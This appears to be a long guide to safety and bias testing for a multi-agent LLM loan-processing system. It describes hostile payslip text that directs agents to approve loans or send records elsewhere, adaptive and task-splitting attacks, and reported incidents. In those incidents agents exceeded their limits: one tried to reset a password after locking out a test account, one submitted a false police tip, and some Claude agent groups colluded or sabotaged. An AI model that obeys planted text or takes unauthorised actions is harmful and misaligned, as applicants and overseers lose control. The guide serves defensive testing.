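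An applicant can alter a payslip but can't rewrite the lender's prompts, so the figures for planted text look like the relevant ones, but they may be too optimistic. Zheng and colleagues observe that agents treat the output of some tools as authoritative. This could matter if the lender uses a separate program to extract text from scans, because a hostile sentence in a payslip will then reach the intake agent as a tool result.

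The lender's developer can build its own test by taking 300 applications that the rules would refuse and adding hostile text to the payslips. Some of the text is an instruction to approve the application, and some is an instruction to send a record elsewhere. The developer also runs each application without the added text to distinguish successful attacks from ordinary errors. A program then compares the decisions and checks the recipient of every outgoing message.

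The developer also needs genuine payslips that contain instructions, such as to keep the document for tax purposes or report mistakes to the payroll office. A filter that stops every document containing an instruction would catch most attacks, but it would also stop many honest applicants. If it stopped 2% of honest applications, staff would have about 40 extra cases a month.

Structured hand-offs also help to contain hostile content. A field that accepts only a number can't carry a hostile sentence to the next agent, although fields for names and addresses still can.

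### Repeated attempts and testers who adapt

A hostile applicant whose first payslip fails can upload another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, 25 attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. The personal agent imagined earlier, which submits the same application forty times with small variations, would have an 87% chance. Testing 300 attempts without a success can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate 25 attempts would still have about a 22% chance of at least one success.

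Repeated attack attempts are not independent in practice. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes attacks on a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate across five attack goals was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent and the goals equally hard, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time for some goals and succeeded quickly for others. Developers should report the success rate for each goal, because an average can hide a goal that attackers always achieve.

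They can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is only 14%. A cap of three applications per person would therefore help the lender, although someone could get around it by applying under several names.

The same government test shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then had testers develop new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Running only the benchmark would have mainly tested the model's resistance to attacks its maker could already have known about.

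Feng and colleagues automated this kind of tester in a system called VERA, in which a second model pursues a harmful goal over up to ten messages. It receives the agent's replies, tool calls and any changes to the environment, and it rephrases its request after a refusal. The researchers built 1,600 cases from about 800 papers and ran them on four agent products, including Codex and Claude Code, each working as a single agent. The tester succeeded in 90.6% of runs with messages alone and 93.9% when it could also tamper with tool results.

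Feng and colleagues credit the adaptive tester with a 20-point gain because the agents completed only 70.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks. The comparison doesn't support this, because a harmless task counts as complete only if several steps all succeed, whereas an attack succeeds with a single harmful action. To measure the value of adapting, they would need to compare the tester with a fixed script on the same harmful goals.

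Their results suggest that capable agents are also more useful to attackers. The four products ranked in the same order on harmless tasks as on attacks by message, with Claude Code highest on both and OpenClaw lowest. Four products are too few to confirm this, and OpenClaw also had more infrastructure failures, which would lower both of its figures.

The lender's applicants can only upload documents, so they have much less opportunity to adapt than a tester who can send ten messages. If the lender added a chat window, that would change, and the developer would have to repeat the safety tests.

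Fixed attacks remain useful for comparing versions, since every version faces the same attempts. Before release, testers can let people or models adapt their attacks for a set period, record how many attempts they make, and add every successful attack to the fixed set. VERA keeps its successful runs in a form that testers can replay.

### Harmful requests, whole and in parts

Some harmful requests come directly from users. An applicant might ask the lender's application which debts to leave off the form. If staff can question the agents about past loan applications, an employee might ask where a former partner now lives.

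Most public tests of such requests, including the SafePro tests described earlier, use a single agent. In Zheng and colleagues' travel tasks, harmful requests from the user succeeded 22% of the time with Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 14% with Qwen-Plus. Some of these agents paid from another person's account because the user falsely claimed to have permission.

Dividing a task can make its purpose harder to see, because each request can look like routine office work. The employee could ask one agent whether a person with a certain name has applied, then ask another for a copy of the last letter to that applicant, which shows their address.

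VERA includes cases in which the tester splits a harmful task into steps. These runs succeeded 88.5% of the time, the second-highest rate among eleven groups of attack methods, but that rate appears to include harmless versions of the cases as well as attacks. All the steps went to one agent, which could in principle have noticed that together they made up a harmful task.

TAMAS comes closer to testing a divided task. In some of its cases, two of the four agents have hostile instructions and work together, and TAMAS counts the attack as successful only if both do their part. When GPT-4o agents took turns, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one used its attack tool in 48%. If that tool exported applicants' records, the records would be exposed even though the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. The lender should therefore count partial completions separately.

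Neither benchmark tests the employee's method, where every agent is honest and each receives a harmless-looking part of the task. The developer has to build that test, which can present each harmful task in three ways: whole to the application, split among its agents, and split into parts that all go to a single-agent baseline. If the application refuses the whole task but completes it in parts, while the single agent detects the pattern, the division of work is causing the failure.

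The developer should pair each harmful request with a legitimate one that looks similar. For example, one employee may want an applicant's address for a harmful purpose, while the employee assigned to the case needs it because a letter was returned undelivered. The two requests could be worded identically, so no model can reliably tell them apart from the text alone. A rule that lets employees open only the cases assigned to them would block the first request and allow the second. The developer can then measure how many legitimate requests the rule blocks.

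### Data that reaches the wrong agent or customer

The lender's plan already includes a test for leaks into letters, in which each applicant's documents contain a unique made-up phrase. The developer can also use these phrases to find leaks inside the application by searching for them in the messages between agents, the shared memory and the information agents send to tools.

Those internal channels can leak far more than the final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied systems in which a coordinator agent assigns work to others. It found leaks in 68.8% of messages between agents and 27.2% of final outputs, and reports that checking only the outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That 41.7% is almost exactly the difference between the other two figures, so it may be a share of all cases tested rather than of violations. If every leak in an output also appeared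 in an internal message, checking outputs alone would miss about 60% of leaks.

A leak between agents is usually less serious than sending the same information to a stranger. Suppose the intake agent passes on an applicant's medical bills when the assessor needs only income and debts. The bills haven't left the lender unless the assessor runs on another company's model, but they are now in the assessor's context and probably in its logs, and a later agent may repeat the details in a letter.

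One customer's data can leak to another without an attacker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes how one agent can extract the wrong customer number from a conversation and pass it on. The next agent treats the number as correct and retrieves somebody else's account. At the lender, this could put another customer's bank statement in an applicant's letter even if every agent followed its instructions.

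To test for this, the developer should make mix-ups likely. The test database can include pairs of applicants with the same surname, similar reference numbers or a shared address, and the application can process each pair in succession without clearing its memory. Searching for exact phrases won't reveal every leak, because an agent may paraphrase what it has read. The developer can also add an unusual fact to each file, such as a debt to an invented shop, and have people check a sample of letters for facts from the wrong file.

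The main defence against leaks is to give each agent less data, but this can make its work worse. A letter agent that never sees the applicant's income can't leak it, but it also can't print the figure that would have let the care worker spot the mistake. The developer can remove one field at a time from each hand-off and rerun the cases. If the letters stay correct and complete without a field, the agent didn't need it.

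Security frameworks give limited help with data leaks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a scale of 1 to 3. Data leakage averages 1.34, the second-lowest of nine categories. The OWASP initiative ranks first overall with 65.3% coverage, but that percentage seems to be its average score divided by 3, in which case a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The review compares documents and does not test applications, so developers can use it to find gaps in guidance but not to estimate how often systems leak data.

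### Actions that nobody asked for

Agents can also do damage when nobody involved is acting maliciously. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Microsoft's tests of the system. A configuration mistake prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password.

In a few other cases, the agents sought help from people. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom-of-information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. Trying again and asking for help are sensible responses to an obstacle, and nobody had told the agents what limits applied.

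Newer models still do this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a police tip form claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but didn't mention submitting forms. Police flagged the tip as spam and didn't investigate. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, and has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

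In both cases, the agent had a list of forbidden actions or no list, and it found an action its developers hadn't considered. A list of permitted actions is safer. The lender's letter agent should be able to send a letter to the applicant's address on file and do nothing else outside the company.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. It also notes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle more as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The lender's fixed chain is closer to the easier case.

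*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under strict limits. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and its only outside connection was through a gateway to the model, a code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The team finished in 28.7 hours, so these controls still allowed the agents to do substantial useful work.

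But a mathematical proof requires no contact with the public. The lender can't cut its letter agent off from the public, because that agent's job is to send letters. The lender has to check each of the agent's actions instead, and both people and models make mistakes when they do these checks.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. That suggests they were approving out of habit, though most of the requests may have been harmless. Forkast reports that an automatic alternative, in which a model approves actions for the user, blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager actions. A check with those error rates would block about eight of 2,000 good letters a month, but would let through about one in six letters that the agent had no authority to send.

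At the lender, the most important unauthorised action is sending a decision without the required review. When the reviewer agent flags a case, a member of staff has to approve the letter. The developer can run 300 flagged cases in which nobody responds for three days, the approval page returns an error, or the applicant writes that the money is urgent. A program then checks for letters sent without prior approval from a staff account. The original plan has no row for this hazard, so the developer adds one, with a pass mark of zero unapproved letters, before running the test.

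The developer should count the letter agent's attempts to send unapproved letters as well as the unapproved letters it sends. If the mail service returns an error, the attempt causes no harm, but only because another part of the system stopped it. The best control is a mail service that rejects any flagged letter without an approval code from the staff system. With this control, no unapproved letters should be sent, and the number of attempts shows how heavily the lender relies on that one control.

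The workflow can also skip the review. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns about approval systems that automatically carry out an action if nobody responds in time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a request just before a weekend, but a public holiday would have the same effect without an attacker. After a timeout, the lender's application should pass the case to another member of staff and continue to hold the letter.

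The control can delay correct approvals. An applicant who needs money by Friday is worse off if the approval waits until Monday, so the developer should record how long flagged cases take and how many letters go out without review.

### What a pass on a public benchmark leaves open

These evaluations differ in whether they test several agents or one, and in the kind of harm they measure.

| Evaluation | Agents in each test | Main subject | Result |
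|---|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues, TAMAS | Four | Hostile text and compromised agents | Hidden instructions succeeded 27% of the time with a manager and 56% with turn-taking |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, AgentLeak | Several | Data leakage | 68.8% for messages between agents, 27.2% for final outputs |
| Zheng and colleagues, Risky-Bench | One | Attacks during everyday services | 25% to 60% success, depending on the model |
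| Zhou and colleagues, SafePro | One | Harmful professional tasks | Judges rated 22% to 70% of results unsafe |
| Feng and colleagues, VERA | One | A hostile user who adapts | 90.6% success with messages, 93.9% with tampered tool results too |
| US AI Safety Institute | One | Hidden instructions | 11% with the best existing attack, 81% with the best new one |

The rates can't be ranked because each evaluation gives the attacker different powers and defines success differently. None of the evaluations tests the lender's prompts, tools or documents. TAMAS, for example, gives its agents extra tools that exist only for the attacks. An application without such tools might do much better, but its ordinary tools could allow harm that the benchmark doesn't test for.

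A good result in one framework may not hold in another. In TAMAS, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 15 with AutoGen's Swarm design, in which each agent chooses who acts next, and 91 with CrewAI's sequential design. Passing one benchmark also does not predict passing another. Zheng and colleagues found that models that looked safe on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks, could still be quite vulnerable when the risk arose during an ordinary delivery or booking.

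Small samples add to the uncertainty. In TAMAS, GPT-4o running in Magentic-One obeyed 4 of 50 hidden instructions (8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. Published attacks also become less useful as tests over time, because model makers can train against them and an attacker who knows that will try something else.

Public benchmarks are more useful for ruling out models. If a model follows half of the hidden instructions in a simple public test, the lender's developer has good reason to choose another model before making any hostile payslips for further tests.

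## Bias tests for decisions about people

Bias tests compare how an LLM application treats different groups of people. The lender's developer needs two kinds, because each can miss bias that the other would find. A group comparison compares the results for all the men in a test with those for all the women. A matched-pair test runs each loan application twice, changing only a protected attribute, such as sex.

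### Approval rates and error rates

The developer runs test applications from 500 men and 500 women through all four agents, which approve 62% of the men and 54% of the women. The approval-rate gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 500),

or about 2 to 14 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size is very uncertain.

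The ratio of approval rates is 54/62, or 0.87. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions a common limit of 0.8, which corresponds to the "80% rule" in legal writing on discrimination. The lender's result is above that limit, but its interval, 0.78 to 0.97, extends below it. The ratio also depends on which outcome the developer counts. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.98, but the second group would be refused at twice the rate of the first.

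Neither measure depends on who deserved a loan. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could match the approval rates of two groups by approving qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other. To detect that, the developer has to compare the approvals with the correct decisions, which the lender's test cases already include.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who meet the lending rules | 320 | 300 |
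| Of these, approved | 304 (95%) | 264 (88%) |
| Applicants who don't meet the rules | 180 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 6 (3.3%) | 6 (3.0%) |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants that the application approves, and the gap in this rate is 7 points, with an interval of about 3 to 11. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that the application approves, and the gap is 0.3 points. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same for every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that requires only equal true positive rates.

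An application that made no mistakes would approve 64% of the men and 60% of the women, so half of the 8-point gap comes from the lending rules and the applicants' finances. The other half comes from errors by the intake agent, which misreads 20% of the many fortnightly payslips the developer included in this test. Of the qualified applicants, 180 women and 80 men are paid fortnightly, and these misreadings cause all 36 wrong refusals of women and all 16 of men.

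### Which measure suits which harm

The gap in true positive rates is the most useful measure of lost opportunity, because it shows whether qualified applicants from one group are wrongly refused more often. The gap in false positive rates is the most useful measure for loans that people can't afford. A lender worried about both can use equalised odds. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends equalised odds where reliable correct answers exist, but warns that it may not close the gap between groups. If the lender fixed every payslip error, its application would satisfy equalised odds but still approve women at a rate 4 percentage points lower than men, because of the lending rules. Only the approval rates would show this difference, and they would not show whether the law allows those rules.

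A lender may also want equal precision, which means that the same share of approved loans is repaid in each group. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this can conflict with equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the result, which follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

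Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 600 of 1,000 in group B. The lender approves 720 of A's good payers and 80 of the others, and 540 of B's good payers and 60 of the others. In both groups, the true positive rate and the precision are 90%. But the lender approves 40% of the people in group A who wouldn't repay, and only 15% in group B. It could equalise those rates only by giving up equal precision or equal true positive rates. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof for loans. The conflict disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender's predictions are perfect.

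Conflicts between bias measures matter less before release than afterwards. In a test, the correct answer is whatever the lending rules require, and an LLM application can follow them almost perfectly. In live use, the lender also learns which borrowers repay. It can't predict repayment perfectly, so it has to decide which measure takes priority. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

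### Matched pairs and identical reruns

A group comparison can't show whether an applicant's sex affects the agents' decisions, because the men and women in it have different finances. The developer therefore takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, one with a male applicant and one with a female applicant. The system approves only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 30, so the decisions differ in 90 pairs (9%).

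The developer also runs 1,000 loan applications twice without changing anything, and 92 of the decisions differ between runs. Under the lender's plan, the system passes if changing the applicant's sex alters no more decisions than an identical rerun does. The system meets this standard, but the standard is too weak.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why. If changing the attribute shifts the probability of approval by *δ*, the expected share of pairs with different decisions is

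average share that differ in identical reruns + *δ*².

A shift of 3 percentage points adds only 0.0009 to the share of pairs in which the decision changes, or about one pair in 1,000. Counting changed decisions is therefore a poor way to detect a small but consistent bias.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If sex made no difference, each of the 90 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, and the result is strong evidence that the application disadvantages women. The net effect is 3 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 5.

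The lender should keep the original pass mark and add a limit on the net difference. The new limit needs to be tested on fresh pairs because the developer has already seen these results. The test would need about 3,500 pairs to show that the net difference is below 1 point, even if the changes split evenly.

The rerun comparison is still useful because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If swapping the person's sex changed 45 decisions against women and 45 against men, while identical reruns changed only 20, sex would clearly be affecting some decisions even though the net difference was zero.

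Developers have to measure this variation on their own application. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests of six models acting as hospital agents, between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions differed between identical runs, depending on the model. For one model, 2.2% of decisions about sending a patient to intensive care differed, compared with 17.9% of decisions about advising caution with controlled drugs. The second type of decision had no written criteria, which may explain some of the variation.

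### What to change in each pair

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-department decisions, changes the patient's stated gender and first name together. It also tests each change separately, and leaves out cases, such as pregnancy, where the swap would be implausible. The lender's developer has to change the name on every payslip and bank statement, and leave out documents that mention maternity pay. Age is harder to swap, because a 25-year-old can't have worked for one employer for 30 years.

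Names can also suggest social class, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed for their own test names in *AgentFairBench*. A difference in how a model treats two names may therefore not be about race or sex alone. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group to distinguish the effect of one unusual name from a group-wide effect.

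The developer can test for bias from details other than the name, such as the pay period, by changing those details instead. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, did this with 8,373 real US mortgage applications. They kept each applicant's finances the same but placed the home once in a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once in a mostly white one with similar incomes. Three of four models rejected the application significantly more often when the home was in the neighbourhood with the large minority population. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on homes in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

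These models were small, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a lender could leave out. The prompt also omitted credit scores and other facts that lenders normally have, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood.

The study also shows why the lender should compare its refusal letters. Mistral-7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it listed "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% of the time for the white one. Like the care worker's letter, a letter that lists "Other" gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute.

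If a matched-pair test finds no bias, the developer should check that the test could have detected one. One way is to tell the assessor to treat women slightly more harshly and see whether the test detects it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), none of 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But the audit reliably detected planted biases only when they were larger than the effects in dispute, so it could have missed small biases.

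### Whether discussion between agents adds bias

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias of single models predicts the bias of a group of them. They ran ten models alone and in multi-agent systems, most of which contained three different models. The first task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, using 488 records from the Adult Income dataset. The second was to predict whether bank customers were a high credit risk, using 763 records from the German Credit dataset. They tested 12 systems on the first task and 8 on the second.

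The agents discussed each case in one of two formats. In the Memory format, every agent saw the others' answers and suggested improvements. In the Collective Refinement format, each agent drafted an answer alone, then revised it after reading the other drafts. The discussion ended when all the agents agreed, or after five rounds.

The paper highlights three systems from the income task. The table gives the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

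| Models | Each model alone | Memory | Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its models, and the second had a smaller one. The third did about as well as its best model in the Memory format.

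Madigan and colleagues then compared every system with each of its models. In the median comparison, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data, but increased the precision gap by 6% and 10%. Some comparisons showed much larger increases. At the 95th percentile on the income data, the accuracy gap rose by 38% and the precision gap rose more than fivefold. For the accuracy gap on the credit data, the paper reports a 95th percentile increase of 45%, but its table of results gives about 300%.

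Madigan and colleagues conclude that discussion can amplify bias by up to a factor of ten. They calculate the change as

(system's gap − model's gap) / model's gap,

which becomes very large when the model's gap is close to zero. On the income data, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 2.3 points, and the third system in the table had one of 25.6 points in the Memory format. That is an elevenfold increase. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was in the same system, had a gap of 27.7 points alone, so compared with that model the system reduced the gap. The three largest increases in the precision gap all use Grok 4's 2.3 points as the starting figure.

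In the credit data, GPT-4.1 nano had a gap of 0.3 points in its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. One system that included it had a gap of 5.7 points. This is an even larger multiple, 19 times, but a rise of only 5.4 points. The lender should therefore report changes in percentage points, with an interval.

### How much of the difference could be chance

The paper gives no confidence intervals or group sizes for its 488 income records. About a third of the people in the full dataset are women, so if the sample is similar, it has about 327 men and 161 women. The 11-point gap between 76% accuracy for men and 87% for women would then have a margin of error of about 7 points.

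That margin is too wide for comparing systems, because every system saw the same records. If two systems get the same case wrong, that case can't explain a difference between them. What matters is the share *q* of cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The margin of error for the difference between their gaps is then roughly

1.96 × √(*q* / 327 + *q* / 161).

The margin is about 4 points if *q* is 5% and about 6 points if *q* is 10%. The first system's gap was 2.4 to 2.7 points larger than GPT-4.1's. That difference would be clearly more than chance only if the system and GPT-4.1 disagreed on less than about 2% of cases, which is unlikely because the system includes two other models. The table's first example is therefore weak evidence that discussion created bias.

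The precision gaps are even less certain. Only about 11% of women in the full dataset earn more than $50,000, so a sample of this size would include about 18 of them. If a system predicted a high income for 20 women, its precision for women would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Even the rise from 2.3 to 25.6 points could be partly due to chance.

Madigan and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for bias, and that advice still holds. Their results give no reason to think a developer could predict the system's gap from the gaps of its separate models. Their evidence doesn't establish how often discussion among the models makes bias much worse.

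### What happens when an agent is told to be biased

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias and measured how much of it reached the final decision. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course. One or more agents had a hidden instruction to favour either female or male students in borderline cases without mentioning it.

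Their measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), compares predictions with and without the instruction:

FBS = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂).

Here *b* is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and *r* is the rate with it. Group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. Suppose the lender's assessor is instructed to favour men. If refusals fall from 38% to 35% for men and rise from 46% to 50% for women, FBS is 3 + 4 = 7 points, or 0.07. The formula subtracts the original rates, so it leaves out any bias the application already had, and an application with a large gap between groups could have an FBS of zero.

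Wu and colleagues tested three pipelines. The simplest has one prediction agent. The second adds an explanation agent, which summarises patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The full pipeline also has a conventional machine-learning predictor and a judge agent. It uses the conventional predictor's result if the prediction agent agrees with it, and the judge agent's decision otherwise.

FBS varied widely between models. On the mathematics course, with a single agent told to favour women, it was 0.088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.387 for Gemini 3. When every language-model agent in the full pipeline was biased, it was 0.103 for GPT-5.4 and 0.366 for Gemini 3. Wu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's FBS as near zero in almost all conditions, although it reached 0.165 in one.

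According to the abstract, when all the agents are biased, the system's bias can exceed the sum of the separate effects. The next table compares the two for the mathematics course and the instruction to favour women. "Sum" is the total of the FBS values from biasing each agent separately, and "together" is the FBS value from biasing all of them at once.

| Model | Two agents: sum | Two agents: together | Full pipeline: sum | Full pipeline: together |
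|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.131 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The combined effect exceeds the sum in four of the ten comparisons and falls below it in six. Each test set had only about 79 students, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. The two clear differences are both for Gemini 3, whose combined effect is well below the sum with two agents and well above it in the full pipeline.

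The design of the pipelines probably explains this. With two agents, biasing the prediction agent alone changes most of the borderline cases, so a second biased agent has little left to change. In the full pipeline, a biased judge has almost no effect alone because few cases reach it. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the conventional predictor more often, which sends more cases to the judge. If the judge is biased too, the two effects reinforce each other. A developer therefore can't estimate the worst case by adding up the results of single-agent tests.

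### Finding the agent that causes a gap

The method depends on the type of gap. For the payslip errors, the developer can replay the cases with corrected intake records, as described earlier for robustness tests. The wrong refusals disappear, and the approval gap falls from 8 points to 4. The errors therefore come from the intake agent, and the remaining 4 points come from the rules and the applicants' finances.

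Measuring an agent's contribution to the bias in the matched pairs requires a different change, because both versions have the same finances. Morla and colleagues define that contribution as the difference that appears when only the demographic information reaching the agent changes. Their benchmark doesn't measure this, since each test is a single call to a model. The lender's developer can measure it by replacing the applicant's name with a case number for one agent and restoring the name for the next.

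This takes more pairs than the original test, because the developer is now comparing several uncertain results. With 4,000 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Agents that see the name | Net decisions against women |
|---|---|
| Intake, assessor and reviewer | 120 |
| Assessor and reviewer | 114 |
| Intake and reviewer | 16 |
| Intake and assessor | 126 |
| Assessor only | 109 |

Each result has a margin of error of about 37, so only the third row clearly differs from the first. Hiding the name from the assessor removes most of the bias. The last row is useful because two agents could each cause the bias alone. Hiding the name from only one of them would then change little, and the developer might wrongly clear both. The letter agent isn't in the table because it runs after the decision, but it could still give men and women different reasons.

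The developer can also remove the reviewer and rerun the pairs. If the net difference grows, the reviewer was correcting some of the assessor's bias.

Another test measures how far a new bias spreads from each agent's position. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced selected agents' answers with openly sexist ones and compared the results with normal runs. They tested five agents in five topologies, and chains and cycles were generally the most affected. In a chain of Gemma-4-26B agents, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. In a topology with one central agent, a biased answer from that agent had much more effect than one from an agent at the edge.

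Their results also show that a small gap between groups can hide many changed decisions. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, the replacement changed up to 20% of final decisions, but the gap in true positive rates hardly changed because the effects were similar in both groups or cancelled out. In other runs, agents explicitly rejected the sexist argument and still reversed their decisions. The developer should therefore compare decisions case by case.

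All five agents in these chains did the same task, unlike the lender's agents, and the injected text was far cruder than the bias a lender is likely to encounter. So the exact percentages won't apply to the lender's chain, but the lender can run the same test on it.

### Small and overlapping groups

Testing men against women and younger against older applicants can miss bias against people who belong to two groups. Suppose an application has these approval rates, with equal numbers in each group:

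| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 54% |
| Women | 54% | 66% |

Men and women both have an average approval rate of 60%, and so do younger and older applicants. Neither comparison shows a gap, although the approval rate for younger women is 12 percentage points lower than for younger men.

Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each. The lender's approval gap had a margin of error of 6 points with 500 people per group, but the margin would be about 19 points with 50 per group. The developer can create more test applications for small groups, aiming for about 2,000 per group to reduce the margin to 3 points. It may be impossible to get that many real applications. Agarwal and colleagues had only 44 pairs for Black neighbourhoods in California and advise caution with that result.

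Matched pairs help because both versions in a pair have the same finances, but a test that uses them can be too small to be useful. If only five decisions change and all five go against the same group, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. At least six changes in the same direction are needed to fall below the usual 5% significance threshold. A small test with no significant difference should therefore count as inconclusive.

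Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. Six groups make 15 pairs, and if the tests were independent, testing every pair at the 5% level would give a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the significance threshold so that only a small share of the reported differences should be false.

Morla and colleagues found a less obvious mistake in their own earlier draft. They had given each applicant profile six names, covering three racial groups and two sexes, and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two identical runs. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually larger than the difference between two. If scores are normally distributed, a ratio of about 2.25 is expected even without bias.

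The correct comparison is between six versions with different names and six identical runs. Another option is to shuffle the group labels within each set of six many times and count how often the shuffled groups' average scores differ as much as the real groups' do. In the corrected results, four hiring tests showed a small but significant effect, and names suggesting white men scored lowest in each. The lender should therefore test for bias in both directions rather than assume which group will be worse off.

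### Using a conventional predictor as a check

Telling an agent to be fair doesn't reliably reduce bias. Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The study didn't use the models' usual prompt format, which may have changed how they responded to the instructions.

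Wu and colleagues' full pipeline is an alternative because it includes a conventional predictor that doesn't use the agents' prompts. When only the prediction agent was biased towards women, average FBS on the mathematics course was 74% lower than in the two-agent pipeline. The reduction ranged from 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84% for Gemini 3. When all the agents were biased, the reduction for Gemini 3 was only 26%, because the biased judge decided the cases where the two predictions differed.

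This is moderate evidence that a conventional predictor can limit the influence of one biased agent. The full pipeline adds the predictor and the judge at the same time, so the results don't show how much each contributes. FBS also can't reveal bias in the predictor. A predictor trained on the lender's past decisions could repeat old discrimination in every run, and FBS would subtract it as part of the starting point.

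The lender could more simply use an ordinary program to apply its affordability limit. The limit is arithmetic, so the program doesn't have to learn from past decisions. It needs only income and repayments, and if it isn't given the applicant's name, the name can't affect its answer. If the program and the assessor disagree, the case should go to staff, because another language model might share the assessor's bias. The lender should still test the result with both group comparisons and matched pairs, because the program would also refuse the care worker if a fortnightly income of 1,600 were recorded as monthly pay.

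## Tests for stereotypes and shared preferences that arise between agents

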